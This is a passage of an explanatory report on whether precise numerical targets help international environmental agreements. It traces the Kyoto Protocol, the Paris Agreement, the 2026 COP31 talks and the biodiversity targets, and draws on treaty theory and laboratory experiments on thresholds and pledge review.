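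The arms treaties signed around the end of the Cold War also look like exceptions to the theory, because they made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was breaking up, so the cuts may have gone less far beyond what would have happened anyway. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. They also suggest that deep agreements may need small memberships, but say they do not know whether this trade-off is real.

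Their argument still affects how to read the climate convention's record. The fact that a government filed its plans and reports does not show that it would also have kept a promise to cut emissions.

### Giving each state its own number

The ten-state example sets one duty for everybody. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this assumption produces the trade-off. In one earlier model, eleven states vote on a single permitted level of pollution, and the state in the middle gets its way. The third-greenest state decides the limit if only the five greenest take part, but the sixth-greenest decides it if all eleven do, so adding reluctant members weakens the limit for everyone.

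But a reluctant state wants to keep its own pollution high and has no reason to want its neighbours to pollute more, so relaxing their limits does nothing to win it over. It would be better to let that state make a smaller cut while the others keep their strict limits.

Gilligan works this out for five states. Without a treaty, four of them would each choose a pollution level of 1 and the fifth would choose 2, for a total of 6. One of the four greener states proposes a treaty that assigns each member its own limit.

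| | All five join | The fifth state is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Each of the other three greener states | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total pollution | 2.182 | 3.465 |

In this case, the broader treaty is also deeper. The fifth state makes the smallest proportional cut, but including it still lowers total pollution by more than a third. The three other greener states also accept tighter limits because they get something in return from the fifth.

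The result depends on a rule that the treaty fails for the time being if any invited state refuses it. The fifth state would be better off outside, where it would benefit from the others' cuts without making any, and only the unanimity rule prevents this. Most real treaties enter into force without some of the states they were meant for. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation and does not claim that the model covers multilateral bargaining in general. The trade-off also remains wherever members have to share one policy, as with a common currency.

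If each of the ten imaginary states accepted the most demanding duty it was willing to bear, all ten would take part and their total effort would be 1 + 2 + … + 10, or 55. The best uniform treaty reaches only 30, with about half of them. A treaty can therefore give each state its own number instead of having no number at all. The Kyoto Protocol set individual targets for industrialised countries in this way.

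Negotiators would have to find out how much each state would really bear, and every state has a reason to understate it. Agreeing on ten numbers also takes longer than agreeing on one adjective, which matters when a summit is weeks away. The sum of 55 is therefore a maximum, and real bargaining would probably achieve much less.

The trade-off may also weaken once a group has an agreement to build on. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it applies to the first trade deal among a large group of states with different preferences, but not to follow-up agreements. This would favour starting with a framework and adding detail later, but the finding may not carry over to climate agreements, because states that protect the atmosphere can't withhold the benefits from outsiders as trade partners can.

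### What happens after governments agree

Kassab's *Agree to Disagree?*, a statistical study of international environmental agreements, reports that vagueness made countries *less* likely to ratify, contrary to the usual view. Countries that did ratify vague agreements went on to emit more carbon dioxide. The design features listed in the study include incentives for developing countries as well as numerical targets, reporting and sanctions. An agreement without funding gives poorer states less reason to join, so some of the effect may come from missing funds rather than missing targets. The higher emissions are also hard to interpret, because governments may choose vague wording for the problems they find hardest.

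That last difficulty affects nearly all research on treaty language. If states save their weakest wording for their most burdensome promises, poor performance could be due to the wording or to the burden. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, got around this problem by studying the Paris Principles, which set out how countries should design national human rights institutions (and are unrelated to the Paris climate treaty). A handful of practitioners drafted the principles over a couple of days in 1991, in some haste and with little information. Governments then adopted the text in a non-binding UN resolution in 1993, without first weakening the parts they disliked. The strength of the wording was therefore less closely related to how difficult governments would find each provision.

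The two researchers compared 22 provisions across more than 100 institutions. Some provisions use "shall" to describe an institution's powers, and others use "may". In their summary for the political-science website Good Authority, they report that the probability that a country adopted a provision rose from 55 to 74 per cent if the principles strongly recommended it. For weakly recommended provisions, the probability stayed the same or fell. A fall would mean that a weak clause can be worse than none, because governments can treat it as permission to leave something out. In Chile, the minister introducing the law for a new institution defended its lack of power to hear individual complaints by pointing out that the principles did not make that power indispensable.

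This is good evidence that wording can affect what governments do, even in a non-binding text. It is weaker evidence about numbers and deadlines, because the study mainly compares firm with optional wording, and firm wording can still be imprecise. One of the strongly worded provisions, for example, calls for a mandate that is as broad as possible. The same words might also have had less effect on emissions, because writing a power into an institution's charter is much easier than closing coal plants.

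### Laboratory games about thresholds

Experiments can isolate causes that are hard to separate in treaty records. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and every chip in the pool earned each group member €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, everyone suffered a large loss. The instructions did not mention climate change.

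Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. In the basic version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid a loss of €15 each. In a second version, they knew the required number of chips but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was certain but the required number could be anything from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked it after they had contributed. A fourth version combined both uncertainties.

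Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Of the 20 groups that did not know it, 16 contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Average contributions were 150.9 chips in the basic version and 77.2 when only the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

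The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 chips and avoid losing €15, so keeping the pledge is in that player's own interest. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the risk of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05 return per chip. A player who pays €1 for an expensive chip therefore gets back €0.20, even though the group as a whole gains €2.

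Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets on average than those who did, about 166 chips compared with 152, and pledged slightly more. But 82 per cent of them then gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold gave at least as much as they had pledged. All the groups were free to propose exact numbers, so vague language did not cause the failures. If states are unsure where the danger begins, adding a number to the treaty will not by itself give them the incentives that a known threshold would.

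### Laboratory games about review

If governments cannot find a threshold, they can still review one another's promises, as Japan proposed in 1991 and the Paris Agreement later provided. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this kind of review with 195 students in 39 groups of five. Each group could contribute up to 100 chips. It had to contribute more than 50 to have a chance of avoiding a loss of €20 per player, and all 100 to be safe. The students chose a group target, made individual pledges and contributed in two stages.

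Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 to 6 after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's payment. Review raised targets and pledges but had much less effect on contributions. Contributions increased most in groups that graded at the end, where they were 19 per cent higher than in groups with no review, but a gap at least that big would appear about one time in nine even if review did nothing. The average risk of the loss was 62 per cent in those groups and 84 per cent in groups with no review.

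More ambitious groups tended to contribute more. Those that chose the maximum target of 100 chips gave 70 on average, and the rest gave 59. But high pledges did not guarantee high contributions. One or two players who gave little at the start could lower the group's total, partly because others then cut their own contributions, and bad grades did not prevent this. The experiment leaves open whether review would work better if it led to a penalty or made a government answer to its own voters.

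Experiments with students playing for a few euros can show whether an incentive works as a theory predicts. The experimenters assigned the students to groups at random and changed one rule at a time, which nobody can do with treaties. But the effects may be quite different in size for governments. Each student decides alone, anonymously and once, whereas a government answers to ministries, industries and voters, deals with the same countries for decades, and can link climate policy to trade or aid.

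These differences could make governments either more or less likely to cooperate than the students. Long relationships could make governments more reliable than anonymous students. But the students had equal resources and could see exactly what everyone had contributed, while real climate pledges use different units and base years. Barrett and Dannenberg say that laboratory experiments cannot predict what will happen under the Paris Agreement and can only compare behaviour with and without review. The games are therefore stronger evidence for the claim that a known threshold makes cooperation easier than for the claim that governments with such a threshold would succeed nine times out of ten.

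## What happened when the climate goals were made specific?

The closest the 1992 convention came to a target was an aim for industrialised countries to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Their combined emissions in 2000 were a few per cent below the 1990 level, but most of the richer countries missed the aim individually. The group met it because the communist economies collapsed.

As factories closed across eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, emissions there fell by more than a third in ten years, while the richer countries' emissions rose by about 8 per cent. The eastern countries had produced a little under a third of the group's emissions in 1990, so their decline cut the total by roughly a tenth, about twice as much as the richer countries added.

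Germany and Britain, where cuts were comparatively cheap, finished the decade with emissions well below 1990 levels, and the European Union as a whole finished slightly below. Canada's emissions rose by about a fifth, and Japan and Australia also missed the aim. By 1995, Hecht and Tirpak could already report that Japan projected carbon dioxide emissions in 2000 at 3.1 per cent above the 1990 level, and that Canada expected to overshoot.

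The United States is the most instructive case because it voluntarily adopted the target after refusing to be bound by it. In April 1993 President Clinton committed the country to stabilising its emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, and a national plan followed in October. Emissions in 2000 were about 14 per cent above the 1990 level, so the Bush administration's fear that they would exceed its projections was justified.

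### From Berlin to Kyoto

At their first conference, held in Berlin in March and April 1995, the Parties carried out the review that the convention required. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, declared the industrialised countries' commitments "not adequate" and opened negotiations on what should happen after 2000. The mandate called for numerical limits on industrialised countries' emissions and ruled out any new commitments for developing countries (Depledge, 2000, *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*). Governments therefore agreed to exempt developing countries more than two years before they agreed on the numerical limits.

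A negotiating group met eight times under Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, an Argentine diplomat. The convention required that governments see a draft protocol six months before adopting it, which kept the talks moving by giving the group a deadline of 1 June 1997 for a negotiating text. Negotiators dropped a draft article on atmospheric concentrations, for which the 1992 objective had set no figure, and another that would have let developing countries take on commitments voluntarily.

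The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set binding targets for the average emissions of industrialised countries between 2008 and 2012. Together, the targets amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The European Union accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7 per cent, and Japan and Canada 6 per cent each. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen far below that because of its economic collapse. Australia could increase its emissions by 8 per cent.

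The protocol and its later rulebook also added most of the operational detail the convention lacked. They specified which gases counted and how to measure them, and let countries trade emission allowances. A country that exceeded its target would have the excess, plus a 30 per cent penalty, deducted from its allowance for the next period. A compliance committee could also suspend countries from trading, and it suspended Greece in April 2008 over faults in the country's system for estimating emissions.

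In *Climate Change Negotiations*, Purvis (2003), a former American climate official, calls Kyoto the most complex environmental agreement ever negotiated. Governments received 1,300 pages of draft rules in 2000. Purvis thought that successful agreements usually combined a clear long-term goal with modest first steps. Under Kyoto, the United States would have had to accept what looked like a large economic risk immediately, and the agreement still did not define a long-term goal.

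### Why the United States and Canada did not stay

On 25 July 1997, before the Kyoto conference began, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution also opposed new limits on industrialised countries unless the same agreement set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries over the same period. The Berlin Mandate had already ruled out new commitments for developing countries.

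The Senate therefore wanted the treaty to be more specific about what China and India would do. Senators might still have rejected a treaty with targets for everyone. Robert Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state, and some of the 95 may have supported the condition because they expected developing countries to refuse it.

The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. Purvis holds that it had almost no chance of ratification from the start, and that Clinton accepted the terms mainly because the United States had just rejected a treaty banning landmines and did not want to appear isolated again. In March 2001, President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed Kyoto because it "exempts 80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the economy. By then, the United States would have had to cut its emissions by nearly a fifth to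 meet the target.

The American refusal nearly kept the protocol from taking effect. To enter into force, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent and Russia for 17.4 per cent, so if Russia had also stayed out, the rest could have reached only 46.5 per cent.

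Russia could therefore block a treaty that required almost nothing of it and gave it spare allowances to sell. It ratified in late 2004, some months after agreeing terms with the European Union for joining the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. The convention had taken less than two years to come into force. *Bad COP and Not Much “Hopenhagen”*, a Harvard teaching case (Dannecker, Kessler and Giannone, 2023), attributes Russia's delay to Kyoto's top-down method of setting targets. Bargaining is a more likely explanation, because Russia's target was undemanding.

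Australia's target was also generous, yet its government refused to ratify the protocol for ten years, arguing that it left out both the United States and the large developing countries. A new government ratified it in December 2007 as one of its first acts. The target stayed the same, so the change of government must explain the reversal.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 but did not meet its target. In December 2011 it announced its withdrawal, which took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended. The environment minister said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about C$14 billion, and that a treaty without commitments from the United States and China could not work. The protocol's penalties did not stop Canada, because a country that left had no future allowance to lose. Canada stayed in the 1992 convention, which it had not broken.

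### The countries that stayed

Every country that remained in the Kyoto Protocol with a target met it. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) examined the final emissions figures and allowance trades for 36 countries. Twenty-seven kept their own emissions within their limits. The other nine, including Japan, Spain and Norway, exceeded their limits but bought enough allowances or credits to comply.

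Perfect compliance is less impressive than it sounds. Together, the countries beat their targets by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming as the gases emitted) a year. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", spare allowances that countries such as Russia and Ukraine had because their economies had shrunk before the targets began. The count of 36 also leaves out the United States and Canada, the two countries that most obviously had difficulty complying. If both had taken part, the surplus would have been about 1 billion tonnes smaller, but the group would still have met its overall target.

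The protocol's effect on emissions is the difference between what these countries emitted and what they would have emitted without it. In *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2012) studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. Countries that took on targets may have been planning to cut emissions anyway, so the researchers used membership of the International Criminal Court to isolate the treaty's effect. Governments that joined the court were also more likely to ratify Kyoto, but joining it should not itself change a country's emissions.

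"Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations" found that Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce countries' carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods. The share of imported emissions rose, which suggests that some production moved to countries without targets. The paper used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries took on Kyoto commitments, so the result depends on the assumption that membership is unrelated to emissions in other ways. That assumption would fail if, for example, a general preference for international cooperation influenced both court membership and other climate policies.

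Almer and Winkler (2017) used a different method in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*. For each major emitter with a target, they combined countries without targets into an artificial comparison country whose earlier emissions followed a similar path. They found very little evidence that Kyoto had reduced emissions. Together, the two studies suggest that Kyoto had at most a modest effect on emissions within the member countries, and Aichele and Felbermayr's figures imply that it may have had no effect on global emissions.

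Global emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, or by about half in total, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN Environment Programme's latest report on emissions. Much of this growth came from countries that had made no promises under Kyoto, so it does not show that Kyoto's members broke theirs.

### Did fewer states join?

*From Berlin to Bali and Beyond* (Rajamani, 2008) recorded 182 Parties to the Kyoto Protocol, almost as many as the 192 Parties to the convention. But about four-fifths of the protocol's Parties had no emission target, and many of these could earn money from it by hosting projects that generated credits for richer countries. Their willingness to join is therefore weak evidence that states will accept binding numerical targets.

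Only the countries with targets can be used to test the effect of making the goals specific. Of the 38 that received a target at Kyoto, 36 took part to the end of the first commitment period. The other two, the United States and Canada, had together produced almost 40 per cent of the carbon dioxide emissions used to decide whether the protocol could enter into force.

Participation shrank further in the second period (2013–2020). Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained members but took no new targets. The amendment containing the new targets entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Dannecker and colleagues put the protocol's eventual coverage at 14 per cent of global emissions.

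### Copenhagen and self-chosen numbers

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on a successor to Kyoto. China, India, Brazil and South Africa had already announced pledges, and many people expected a binding treaty with commitments for all large emitters. The conference went badly. On its second day, the press obtained a draft that the Danish hosts had discussed privately with 20 to 30 countries, and developing countries objected that it weakened the distinction between rich and poor countries.

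A small group of leaders produced the Copenhagen Accord. The Danish prime minister presented it to the full conference at about three in the morning and proposed a one-hour break for delegates to read it. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua and other countries objected to the procedure. Without consensus, the conference could only "take note" of the text, which left its legal status unclear.

The Accord was more specific than the 1992 convention in some ways. It included a goal to limit warming to 2°C and a target of $100 billion in climate finance for developing countries by 2020. It also asked each country, rich or poor, to record a voluntary emissions target or action. Within a year, 140 countries had expressed support for it. Many of them had resisted binding targets for years, so the voluntary pledges probably mattered more to them than the lack of formal adoption.

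### The Paris compromise

Countries kept arguing over whether the next treaty should set national targets, as Kyoto had, or record what each country offered. In 2013 they agreed to prepare "intended nationally determined contributions", plans in which each government would decide what to promise and how to express it. By the end of October 2015, these plans covered 147 Parties accounting for 86 per cent of global emissions, according to Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*. Most governments therefore arrived in Paris that December knowing what their own pledge would involve.

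The Paris Agreement set a numerical collective goal of holding warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. This is more exact than avoiding "dangerous" interference, but the agreement does not specify whether temperatures may exceed the limit for a few decades and then come down. Some governments had proposed a date for global emissions to peak or a percentage cut. The final text has only a peak "as soon as possible", followed by a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

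Each Party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national contribution that it "intends to achieve", and must pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" its objectives. Rajamani, who worked on the secretariat's drafting team in Paris, describes these as obligations of conduct, not of result. A government must make a real effort to carry out its pledge but does not break the agreement merely by missing it, just as a doctor must treat a patient competently but does not usually guarantee a cure.

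The phrase "with the aim of" had served much the same purpose in the 1992 convention, but different countries now wanted its protection. The European Union and the small island states, which had argued for binding targets before Rio, argued for a duty to achieve the pledges. The United States, China and India opposed such a duty. In 1992 most developing countries had supported binding targets that would apply only to industrialised countries. China's and India's opposition in 2015 suggests that support for a binding target depends heavily on who has to meet it.

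The agreement is firmer about reporting. Every Party must submit a new contribution every five years, with the information others need to understand it. Every two years, it must report its emissions and progress, and outside experts review the report. Many developing countries had wanted separate rules for rich and poor, but accepted a common system with some flexibility for countries with less capacity. A "global stocktake" every five years compares collective progress with the agreement's goals, but does not assess whether any particular country has promised enough.

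One word in the final draft of the Paris Agreement nearly kept the United States out. The draft said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by setting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers noticed that this could create a new legal duty, for which President Obama might need the Senate's consent. Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not accept it. At the closing session, a member of the secretariat read out "should" in place of "shall" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the text.

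The change had little effect on what developed countries were expected to do, since they had already announced targets of that kind. But it allowed Obama to join in 2016 without a Senate vote, and the Paris Agreement entered into force less than a year after its adoption.

| | Climate convention (1992) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective goal | Avoid dangerous interference with the climate | No new long-term goal | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C |
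| National efforts | A soft aim for industrialised countries | Negotiated, binding targets for industrialised countries | A pledge that each country chooses for itself |
| If a country misses its number | No penalty | Loss of future allowances, plus 30 per cent | No penalty |
| United States | Ratified in 1992; gave notice to leave in 2026 | Signed but never ratified | Joined in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

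### Where the pledges stand in late 2026

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports. The withdrawal from the 1992 convention is due to follow on 27 February 2027. The effects of this second step could last longer, because only Parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement. A future president would have to bring the United States back into the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether that would need a new Senate vote.

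About two-thirds of countries have submitted new pledges in the latest round, which was due in 2025 and mostly covers the period to 2035. So the binding duty to file a pledge has not made every country file on time. The UN Environment Programme's October 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), compares the pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals.

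| Change in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out in full | 5–8% lower | 11–15% lower |
| Path to stay below 2°C | 11% lower | 24% lower |
| Path that exceeds 1.5°C by as little as possible | 18% lower | 45% lower |

Global emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Even if countries carry out all their pledges, including those that depend on outside support, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes too high for the 2°C path and 16 billion too high for the 1.5°C path.

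The second gap would have been 25 billion tonnes by the previous year's method. According to the UN report, warming will now unavoidably exceed 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C. The report's new path therefore allows warming to peak at 1.7–1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, which it still treats as consistent with the Paris goal. Most of the apparent improvement thus comes from a less demanding path, which was possible because it was still an open question whether warming could temporarily exceed the limit.

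Warming will reach 2.6°C by 2100 if countries carry out all their latest pledges, and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) had put the figure for pledges at 2.3–2.5°C and estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C. AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) also names the United States as a major cause of the worse outlook. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), which uses its own method, finds that projected warming based on 2030 and 2035 targets is still 2.6°C and concludes that the latest round of pledges has not meaningfully improved the outlook.

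The longer trend is better. Projected warming was 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, according to UN News' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025), and emissions growth has slowed to 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. It is hard to say how much of this the agreement caused. The UN report finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, but it also notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and cheaper solar panels would have cut some emissions whatever governments had agreed.

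Self-chosen targets also make compliance hard to interpret. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, summarizing the report's findings, notes that countries on track to meet their pledges typically have targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway, and that many other countries need stronger policies (Rogelj 2026).

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice set some limits on this freedom. The UN General Assembly had asked the court what international law requires states to do about climate change. In a unanimous advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, the judges treated 1.5°C as the Paris Agreement's primary goal. They held that a country's pledge must be capable of contributing adequately to that goal, and that governments must take serious measures to carry it out. They also held that customary law requires all states to prevent significant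 harm to the climate, so a state cannot escape every obligation by leaving the treaties.

Courts can use the opinion when they decide whether a government has done enough, though it is not binding and gives no formula for an "adequate" contribution. It gives the open wording some of the outside interpretation that the climate convention had lacked for thirty years.

### A vague text that failed

The 2026 climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without agreement on its main political statement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance.

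Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for the pact's collapse because it insisted on an explicit reference to moving away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that often supports developing countries' positions, and say that many of those countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. The two accounts disagree about who was unreasonable, but both say the pact failed because some governments found the text too vague.

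In 1992 the governments that wanted a firm target gave way because a climate treaty without the United States seemed worthless. By the time of Antalya, the convention and the Paris Agreement already existed, and the United States had left one and was leaving the other. Governments that rejected the pact lost only a political statement, so they had less reason to accept weak wording. This explanation is inferred from the circumstances, but it suggests that vague language attracts more support when states are creating an institution than when they are adding a declaration to an existing one.

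About 80 countries went further outside the formal talks and backed a global target for electricity to provide 35 per cent of final energy consumption by 2035. The goal is concrete but does not specify how much any one country has to do. In the formal talks, the Parties could not agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain, so they applied a draft rule that automatically puts unfinished items on the next session's agenda.

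### Precision, exemption or cost?

Dannecker and colleagues attribute the American rejection of Kyoto to its legally binding targets and the way the treaty imposed them from above. American administrations resisted binding targets in both 1992 and 2015 but accepted voluntary ones, which gives this explanation some support. The Paris Agreement also shows that numerical targets do not necessarily deter countries from joining. Nearly every state joined, although most would publish such targets, because each could choose its own and would face no penalty for missing it.

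The United States said it objected to Kyoto mainly because the treaty exempted developing countries. The objection was about competition as well as fairness, since China's emissions were growing quickly and American manufacturers feared losing business to competitors without limits. That fear was reasonable, as there is evidence that some emissions moved abroad. The Paris Agreement ended the formal exemption, but the United States has still left the agreement twice. In 2017 President Trump complained that it would let China increase its emissions for years, so the objection had survived in a weaker form. No treaty has tested whether the Senate would accept binding targets if China and India had them too.

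Cost as an explanation fits Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol best. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and it left just before it would have had to pay for the excess. Cost also explains why Russia and Ukraine had no trouble staying. It explains less about Australia, which refused a generous target under one government and accepted it under the next.

Cost and precision are also hard to separate, because an exact target lets a government calculate what a promise will cost. Canada's minister could give a figure of C$14 billion because the protocol specified how much the country could emit and how it could buy allowances for the rest. Nobody could have made the same calculation for the convention's aim, which Canada had also missed by a wide margin. A precise, binding duty can therefore lead a government to withdraw, even if it would have tolerated the same failure under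 a vaguer one.

The American notice of withdrawal from the 1992 convention does not fit any of these explanations well. The convention exempts developing countries from the soft aim for 2000, but that date passed long ago. Its remaining duties were light enough that presidents of both parties accepted them for more than thirty years, until an administration took office that rejected international climate policy altogether.

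## Did the biodiversity, forest and ozone agreements fare differently?

Cutting carbon emissions is expensive, so Kyoto's difficulties may be a poor guide to how numerical targets work elsewhere. Governments also added numbers and dates to their Rio promises on biodiversity, forests and foreign aid, and mostly missed those targets. The ozone treaties began with wording as open as the climate convention's, but they led to exact limits that nearly every country has met.

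### Three rounds of biodiversity targets

Ten years after Rio, the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity promised a "significant reduction" in the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010. The target set a deadline but didn't specify how large the reduction should be, and governments had no agreed way to measure the rate of loss. They had still clearly failed, and in October 2010 the convention's executive secretary, Ahmed Djoghlaf, urged governments to have the courage to admit it. Scientific American reported that biodiversity scientists blamed the lack of concrete targets and of any way to measure progress. The convention also had no scientific panel like the IPCC until 2012.

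If the scientists were right, more exact targets should have helped. At the same 2010 meeting, in Nagoya, Japan, the Parties adopted the 20 Aichi targets for the next decade. Some had numbers, such as at least halving the loss of natural habitats by 2020. Others were vague, such as making people "aware of the values of biodiversity". For the final assessment, the convention's secretariat divided the targets into 60 elements. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nature* (2020) gives the results.

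| Outcome by 2020 | Elements |
|---|---|
| Achieved | 7 |
| Some progress | 38 |
| No progress, or movement away from the target | 13 |
| Unknown | 2 |

Governments fully achieved none of the 20 targets. The secretariat classed six as "partially achieved", which meant only that governments had met at least one element of each. Target 19, for example, qualified because knowledge about biodiversity had improved, although few people were sharing or applying it.

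The targets were collective, and each country decided what to contribute. Stuart Harrop, a wildlife lawyer, warned in 2012 that they added no obligation on any country to comply. The secretariat later judged about three-quarters of national targets to be poorly aligned with the global ones, according to Dialogue Earth's *World has failed on biodiversity targets*. Only about a tenth were both similar to the global targets and on track. China reported that it would achieve 13 of its own targets and exceed another three. A government could therefore do well against its own targets while the world missed the global ones, much as countries can now meet weak pledges under the Paris Agreement.

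Conservation still prevented an estimated 11 to 25 bird and mammal extinctions between 2010 and 2020, though nobody knows how many of those species would have survived without the Aichi targets. About $78–91 billion a year was available for biodiversity, while governments gave around $500 billion in subsidies that could harm the environment.

### Counting protected areas

Target 11, on protected areas, was the easiest to measure. By 2020, protected and conserved areas were to cover 17 per cent of the world's land and inland waters and 10 per cent of its coastal waters and oceans. The target also had six requirements about quality, none of them numerical. For example, the areas had to include places important for biodiversity, connect well with one another and be managed effectively and fairly.

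Even the percentages depended on an unsettled definition. Governments could count "other effective area-based conservation measures", meaning places that protect nature even if people manage them for another purpose, such as military training. According to Protected Planet, the UN-backed service that tracks these areas, governments did not formally define the term until 2018, eight years into a ten-year target.

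Governments and others submit maps of their protected areas to a world database, which is a joint product of the UN Environment Programme and the International Union for Conservation of Nature and is maintained by a UN conservation centre (IUCN, 2026). Adding up the area is fairly simple, but it is much harder to tell from a map whether a park has enough rangers or whether its managers treat local people fairly.

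According to UNEP's *Protected Planet Report 2020*, recorded protected and conserved areas covered 16.64 per cent of land and 7.74 per cent of the ocean. The land figure was below the 17 per cent target mainly because new areas take time to appear in the database. By March 2023 it was 17.08 per cent (Protected Planet, *Achievement of 17% target for protected and conserved areas now reflected*, 2023). The ocean figure reached its 10 per cent target in April 2026, six years late (UN Statistics Division, *Life below water*, 2026).

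The secretariat announced in September 2020 that governments had met both percentages. Its total of seven achieved elements therefore seems to include at least one that governments had missed. Outsiders can spot this mistake because the target had a number and the database is public, but nobody could check "equitably managed" the same way.

No country faced a penalty for the shortfall at sea, and penalties would have been hard to assign because the target did not divide the 10 per cent among countries. In 2022 governments adopted a larger target of 30 per cent of both land and ocean by 2030. Protected Planet blames an "outsized focus" on percentages for governments' failure to fully implement any of the quality requirements. The ocean figures suggest that this problem persists. Together for the Ocean's *The Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026), a campaign publication, puts effectively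 protected areas at only 3.5 per cent of the ocean. It also estimates that existing national commitments would raise total coverage to 12 per cent by 2030.

### The 2022 framework and its first review

The 30 per cent target belongs to the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which 196 Parties adopted in December 2022. (The United States is still not a Party to the convention.) The framework has 23 targets for 2030, including restoring 30 per cent of degraded ecosystems and cutting harmful subsidies by at least $500 billion a year. Governments also agreed on procedural details that the Aichi targets had lacked, including common indicators, dates for national plans and reports, and two global reviews of progress.

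Many Parties then missed the deadlines. Down To Earth's *Road to Yerevan* (2026) records that only the European Union, Lesotho, Uganda and Switzerland had filed national reports ahead of the February 2026 deadline. The secretariat's draft assessment in July drew on reports from 129 Parties, but only 89 had produced their national plans, due in 2024, in time for it.

Dunne, Dwyer and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *World falling short on 22 of 23 nature targets for 2030*, report from that draft that governments are falling short on 22 of the 23 targets. The exception is Target 8, on limiting the damage that climate change does to biodiversity, and even that result is weak. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) scores Target 8 at 0.75 out of 1, the lowest score in the highest band. Half of the score comes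 from governments' assessments of their own progress, and they considered only 43 per cent of their national targets in this area to be on track.

The draft also shows that a common indicator achieves little if governments don't collect the data. Only five of 125 countries submitted an estimate of pesticide concentrations in the environment. Twenty-two put a value on their harmful subsidies, and 5 per cent of countries had set a numerical target for reducing them.

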